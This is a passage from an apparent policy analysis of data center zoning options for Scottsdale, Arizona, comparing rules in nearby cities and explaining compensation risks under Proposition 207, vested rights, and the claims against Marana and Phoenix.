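An informal slowdown could also count as a moratorium. In the parallel law for sanitary districts, the term includes a "pattern or practice" of delaying permits, but not refusing a permit because the project conflicts with an existing ordinance, according to FindLaw's *§ 48-2033. Standards for adoption of moratorium; extensions; limitations; definitions*. If the same distinction applies to cities, staff can't delay an application while the council debates, but they can reject one that a properly adopted zoning rule forbids. That would explain why Oro Valley's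 pause took the form of a zoning amendment.

Critics of Phoenix's draft rules raised concerns that the utility letter requirement could amount to a moratorium, according to Rose Law Group Reporter. The likely argument is that if no utility can promise power within two years, the requirement stops all new data centers without the findings that state law requires. Scottsdale could reduce that risk by accepting a realistic schedule for delivering power instead of setting a fixed deadline.

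### The rules applied to 47 acres

The main rules compare as follows. The Phoenix distance comes from the May 2025 proposal.

| City | Data centers covered | Approval needed | Distance from homes | Noise limit near homes at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | All but small ancillary ones | Special permit | 150 feet for equipment | 45 dB |
| Mesa | Any that is a principal use | PAD on general or heavy industrial land | 400 feet | No fixed figure in Goodyear's handout |
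| Chandler | All but small ancillary ones | PAD | Set case by case | The measured background level |
| Tucson | Over 25,000 square feet or 20 MW | PAD or planned community development | 2,640 feet | The city's general noise code |
| Marana | Any that is a principal use | Specific plan, similar to a PAD | 400 feet | 50 dBA, plus C-weighted limits |
| Oro Valley | All standalone ones | Not allowed | Not applicable | Not applicable |

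A 135 MW project on 47 acres would face very different rules in Phoenix and Tucson. This comparison assumes a square site, about 1,430 feet on each side, surrounded by homes or streets.

Under Phoenix's rules the project could go ahead if the council approved it, but the council could refuse the permit even if the developer met every other requirement. Keeping mechanical equipment 150 feet from the edges would leave about 29 acres for it, which is plenty. The night limit of 45 dB would be harder to meet, because the center of the site is only about 715 feet from the nearest edge and most of the equipment would be closer. The developer would have to buy quiet cooling equipment and test generators only during the day, a few at a time. It would also need the utility's letter, which could take a long time because the project depends on a new substation.

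The buildings could meet Tucson's size limits, but the homes next to the site would rule it out, however quiet the equipment was. Covering 40% of the lot allows about 820,000 square feet per floor, and 135 MW needs about 930,000 square feet at EdgeCore's density, so two floors would be enough if they fit under the 50-foot height limit. The General Dynamics site would almost certainly fail the half-mile test too, because McDowell Road runs through a built-up part of Scottsdale. The data center section of Tucson's code has no exception to that distance for a well-designed project, so a Scottsdale council that copied it would probably have to amend its own rule before it could approve one there.

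## Property rights law and the timing of new rules

Proposition 207, which Arizona voters approved in 2006, requires a city to compensate landowners when a new land use law lowers their property's value by reducing their existing rights. The Arizona Republic's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* (2026) presents the measure as an obstacle to limits on data centers across the state.

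In reported remarks, no Scottsdale council member has argued that adopting rules early would reduce this risk. Borowsky gave readiness as her reason, and the legal advice she described in July concerned Axon's water. But if the argument holds, the city would have a reason to act early even if Burke is right that a large project is unlikely.

### Which rights count

The Arizona State Legislature's *12-1134. Diminution in value; just compensation*, the core of Proposition 207, entitles an owner to compensation if a law enacted after they acquired the property reduces an existing right to use, divide, sell or possess it, and that change lowers the property's market value.

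Scottsdale's code appears to allow data centers by right in the city's two industrial districts, so an owner there could make a good case that a ban took away an existing right. The owner of a school in a residential district could not, because the code doesn't allow data centers there now.

The date of ownership matters because someone who buys after a rule takes effect presumably pays a price that reflects it. If the council adopted a rule while General Dynamics still owned the McDowell Road site, General Dynamics might have a claim, but a later buyer could not start its own. If a data center developer bought the site before the council adopted the rule, the developer might have the claim and would probably be more eager than General Dynamics to pursue it.

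### How the law measures the loss

The Arizona State Legislature's *12-1136. Definitions* sets compensation at the drop in fair market value that the law caused, as of the day of enactment. Fair market value is the likely price on the open market from a buyer who knows every use the land is suited to. An owner with an office building on the site can therefore count what a data center company would have paid for the land. The profits that company hoped to earn count only as far as they raised the price.

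Measuring the loss on the day of enactment gives a city a financial reason to act early. A confirmed power supply greatly raises the price of industrial land, and nobody has reported one at the General Dynamics site. If a utility committed to supplying the site, the land would be worth more as a data center, and a ban adopted after that could cost the city much more than one adopted before.

### The health and safety exemption

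Proposition 207 doesn't apply to laws that limit a use of property to protect public health and safety. The statute's examples include fire codes, sanitation, traffic control and pollution control. The proposition also exempts limits on recognized public nuisances, laws that federal law requires, and laws that don't directly regulate an owner's land. The last exemption might cover a city water utility's terms for large customers.

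Several cities have used health and safety language in adopting or proposing data center rules. Phoenix announced its 2025 rules as a way to safeguard health and safety. Tucson used almost the same words in the motion that started its changes, and Mesa cited public health, safety and general welfare in its ordinance.

That language may help, but the city must prove that an exemption applies. Fire safety rules for batteries would easily qualify. There is a reasonable case for exempting a noise limit near homes, although direct evidence of harm to health is lacking. A ban justified by a shortage of employment land, one of the reasons Oro Valley's mayor gave, would be much harder to defend as a health measure.

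### Paying or granting a waiver

A claim goes through these steps:

1. The owner sends the city a written demand for a specific amount. The owner doesn't have to apply to build anything first.
2. The city has 90 days to respond. It can agree on a payment, amend or repeal the law, or grant a waiver, which is a binding promise not to enforce the law on that property.
3. If the law still applies to the property after 90 days and the two sides have not agreed on a payment, the owner can sue.
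4. If the owner wins, the court may also award legal costs and reasonable attorney fees, according to Justia's *2010 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2010).

An owner has three years to bring a case, starting when the law takes effect or when it first reduces rights on that property, whichever is later. Adopting a rule early therefore starts the three-year period sooner. If Scottsdale adopted a rule in November 2027, most claims would expire in November 2030.

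A city can usually avoid paying compensation by granting waivers, but a waiver runs with the land, so it also benefits every later owner. The owners with the best claims are those who could have built by right, and a new rule would most need to cover their land. Scottsdale could end up paying no compensation but exempting the most likely data center sites from its ordinance.

Cities can also ask owners to give up their claims in advance. Compute Law Blog reports that cities almost always require this as a condition of approving a developer's request. This works for a rezoning, because the owner wants something from the city, but it doesn't help much with a text amendment, which affects many owners who haven't asked for anything.

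### When a developer's right to build becomes fixed

A vested right lets a developer finish a particular project under the old rules, whereas Proposition 207 offers money or a waiver for a loss in land value.

Arizona courts have generally protected developers from new rules if they hold a building permit and have relied on it by starting substantial construction or spending substantial sums. Owning suitable land is not enough, and filing an application generally isn't either. A city can also lock in the rules for a project earlier, through a development agreement or by approving a "protected development right plan" under state law. State zoning law separately protects existing uses, so the two data centers near the airport could keep operating even if Scottsdale banned new ones.

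Early action helps most with vested rights. No one has applied to build a large data center in Scottsdale, so no such project can have secured a right to be governed by the current rules. An ordinance adopted now would apply to the first application.

If the council waited for an application, it could in principle still change the code before the developer had a permit and had started work. But it might not have time, because Tucson took about a year to draft its rules, and Scottsdale staff could approve a by-right project in the meantime.

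Phoenix chose an earlier cutoff than the courts' general rule. According to AZBEX, it exempted projects that already had site plan approval. Ramos, in *Phoenix adopts data center regulations*, called this grandfathering approved projects.

Neighbors of Menlo Digital's data center in Ahwatukee have filed a notice of claim, a step before a lawsuit. They allege that Phoenix wrongly gave the project that exemption, according to Focal News' *Ahwatukee Residents File $11M Claim to Halt 1M-Square-Foot Data Center* (2026). They want $1 million for lost property value, $10 million for continuing nuisances and a court order to stop construction. Scottsdale won't have to decide which projects to exempt if it acts before any are under way.

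### A hypothetical 40-acre site

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company has owned 40 acres of industrial land since 2015. The land is worth $900,000 an acre, or $36 million, as ordinary industrial land. A buyer who could build a data center there by right would pay another $300,000 an acre, which brings the price to $48 million.

The first three rows below assume that the code allowed a data center by right before the new rule. The last row assumes that an owner always needed a rezoning and that buyers would pay $1 million extra for the small chance of getting one.

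| Allowed by right before? | New rule | Value before | Value after | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ban | $48 million | $36 million | $12 million |
| Yes | Use permit, with an even chance of approval | $48 million | $42 million | $6 million |
| Yes | Noise standard that costs $2 million to meet | $48 million | $46 million | $2 million, or nothing if the health exemption applies |
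| No | Ban | $37 million | $36 million | Probably nothing |

In the last row, the land loses value, but the owner probably has no claim because the ban took away only the hope of rezoning. In the first three rows, the owner could claim without ever having planned a data center, so the city could still face claims if it acts before anyone applies to build one.

Other facts could reduce or eliminate the claim. If no utility could supply the site, buyers might pay only $1 million extra for the right to build a data center, and a ban would cost the city about that much. If the company had bought the land after the ban, it would have no claim.

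### The $350 million claim against Marana

Marana wrote its rules before anyone had applied, but it received a very large claim anyway.

TMR Investors is developing the Tortolita Specific Plan area, about 1,780 acres, and owns most of it. On July 30, 2026, it demanded $350 million under Proposition 207, alleging that the data center rules Marana adopted in December 2024 had lowered the value of its land, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* (2026).

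Accounts differ on whether TMR has sued. Cree calls the action a lawsuit, while Tucson Daily Brief and AZPM's *Marana considers agreement with developer over $350 million data center claim* (2026) call it a claim. The 90-day period that followed the demand ended on October 28, so TMR could have sued by the time of the December coverage. No account reports a ruling on whether TMR is owed anything.

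The reports also don't show how TMR reached its $350 million figure. The proposed waiver would cover up to 93.17 acres, all the industrial land the area's plan allows. The figure works out to about $3.8 million an acre for that land, more than four times what Vantage paid per acre for data center land in Glendale, or about $197,000 an acre for the whole property. Councilmember Jackie McGuire called the claim weak. The claim may depend largely on whether the plan allowed data centers by right before December 2024, which is unclear from the coverage.

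Under the proposed agreement, TMR would drop the claim and could build a data center on the 93 acres without a rezoning or its public hearings. Staff would still review the design. Most of the town's data center rules, including the noise limits it tightened in October, would continue to apply as terms of the contract. TMR would also pay $4 million for public projects and give about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery, but only if someone built a data center.

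Groundwater was one of the main objections. The agreement does not cap pumping, but the operator would have to report it every year and offset it with renewable water, storage credits or a fee that starts at $600 an acre-foot. Councilmember Patrick Cavanaugh said wells in the area were fragile and that losing one would be life changing for neighbors, many of whom have lower incomes.

The council split 3-3 on December 1, with one member not voting, and agreed to take the matter up again on December 15. The motion included a late addition requiring the developer to follow any future changes to the town's data center rules. Staff had not discussed the addition with TMR. Without it, the present terms would continue to apply to those 93 acres unless both sides changed the agreement. A resident pointed out that the agreement has no end date.

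Marana's early start may still have helped. It had detailed standards to write into the contract, whereas a town with no data center rules would have had to negotiate each one from nothing. (It would also have had no claim to settle.)

### Phoenix's waivers

Phoenix adopted its rules in July 2025, when many projects were already planned. Eleven landowners responded with Proposition 207 claims totaling nearly $753 million, by AZBEX's count. In nearly all of the claims, the owners said the city had previously permitted data centers on their land. The amounts are the owners' estimates, and there are no reports that Phoenix has paid any of the claims.

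The reported status of five claims is:

| Owner | Amount claimed | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Sheely family | $112.8 million | Waiver approved in January 2026 |
| LKY | $10 million | Waiver granted; site sold in September 2026 |
| Aligned Data Centers | $75 million | Draft waiver before the council in March 2026 |
| West Buckeye Rd LP | $54 million | Lawsuit filed; no ruling reported |
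| Vintage Partners | Probably $44.6 million | City asked it to drop the claim; homes now proposed |

The Sheely and LKY waivers first came before the council on the same agenda, the City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting November 19, 2025* (2025). The council postponed the Sheely item three times before approving it. According to tldrgov's summary of the city's record, *City Council Formal Meeting* (2026), the final version lifts the special permit requirement but neither approves nor rejects power generation on the site.

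The project on LKY's land is the clearest case of a threatened project going forward. The company bought 5.43 acres near downtown for $3.15 million in 2012 and sold them to the investment firm GI Partners for $14.7 million in September 2026, according to KTAR's *Phoenix data center project moves ahead* (2026). If the sale price is close to the land's value with permission for a data center, LKY's $10 million claim implies that the permission accounted for about two-thirds of that value. This estimate is rough because the sale came more than a year after the rule and the price may reflect other changes.

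Aligned wants to turn a vacant office park in Deer Valley into a data center campus, according to ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims*. The draft waiver in the City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting Agenda* (2026) would excuse the company from the special permit but keep conditions on noise, fire safety, water and energy. Aligned could use only existing power infrastructure nearby and could not seek new transmission lines for more power. It would also give up any future claim over the data center rules.

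The agenda doesn't show how the council voted on Aligned's waiver. Govly's *Phoenix City Council Formal Meeting July 1, 2026* (2026) lists more data center waivers that were before the council on July 1, but doesn't give their outcomes either.

West Buckeye Rd LP has sued over 70 acres, alleging that the rules lowered the land's value by more than $54 million and that meeting the new standards would cost at least $9 million. According to its complaint, Phoenix offered to negotiate in October 2025 but then neither paid nor granted a waiver. Unlike a waiver, the case could produce a ruling on whether requiring a special permit reduces an existing right and whether the city's health and safety purpose exempts the rule.

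Phoenix asked Vintage Partners to drop its claim and redevelop the site, and the company now proposes a mixed-use project that still needs the council's approval, according to Hoodline's *Scottsdale builder yanks plug on Laveen data hub* (2026). The rules may have changed what gets built there, even though other claimants received exemptions.

### Tucson's decision not to ban data centers

Tucson's city attorney's office advised against both a ban and a moratorium because of two state laws, AZ Luminaria reported. The office cited Proposition 207 as the legal risk of a ban. The council feared claims under that law and adopted strict rules instead of a ban, according to AZBEX's *Tucson council approves major data center restrictions*.

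Vivek Bharathan of the No Desert Data Center Coalition told the council that the health and safety exemption could support a ban. Councilmember Miranda Schubert promised to look into it, and the council told staff to keep studying the idea. The attorney warned of risk, but that doesn't establish that a ban would be illegal or that the city would lose.

Tucson's alternative also carries some risk. Councilman Kevin Dahl said he was comfortable with the rules because the council could still refuse each project, and he guaranteed that the current members would reject any hyperscale data center. If buyers believe him, land where data centers were previously allowed by right could lose nearly as much value as it would under a ban, and a lawyer for the owner would certainly quote his statement.

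Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, adopted a moratorium on data centers. The Goldwater Institute, a Phoenix think tank that litigates for property rights, sent the county a letter calling the moratorium illegal, according to *Goldwater Institute Calls Pima County’s Data Center Ban Illegal* (Schmidt, 2026). The letter is an advocacy group's allegation, not a ruling. Most of the county's supervisors say they need the pause while they work out how to regulate the industry.

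### Comparing a ban, a use permit and a noise standard

For Scottsdale's industrial land, the three kinds of rule would create different risks:

| Rule | What an owner loses | Health and safety defense | What a waiver would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The whole right to build a data center | Difficult, especially for small or quiet ones | The ban itself on that land |
| Use permit | The certainty of approval | Uncertain | The public hearing and the council's vote |
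| Noise standard | The freedom to use louder equipment | Strongest, if the city has good evidence | The noise limit, though the city might prefer to defend it |

A ban creates the largest potential claims. A use permit requirement probably creates smaller ones, but the Phoenix claims show that owners will still seek large sums. A noise standard is the safest of the three, as long as engineers can meet it at a reasonable cost. A limit so strict that no data center could comply would affect land values much as a ban does.

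Scottsdale could reduce its exposure to owners' claims by putting the permit requirement and the operating standards in separate parts of an ordinance. If an owner made a strong claim, the council could waive the permit and keep the noise limits, as the Aligned draft and the Marana agreement would do. The council could also write a waiver process into the ordinance. Mesa lets owners whose land already had employment zoning ask for a waiver, according to Compute Law Blog.

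A size threshold would also help. If the council required a permit only above 100 MW, the owner of the hypothetical 40 acres could still sell to someone planning to build a 60 MW data center by right. The land would keep more of its value, so any claim would be smaller. But the council would not get to vote on that data center, which would be at least four times as large as either of the city's existing ones, so the noise and water standards would have to be adequate on their own.
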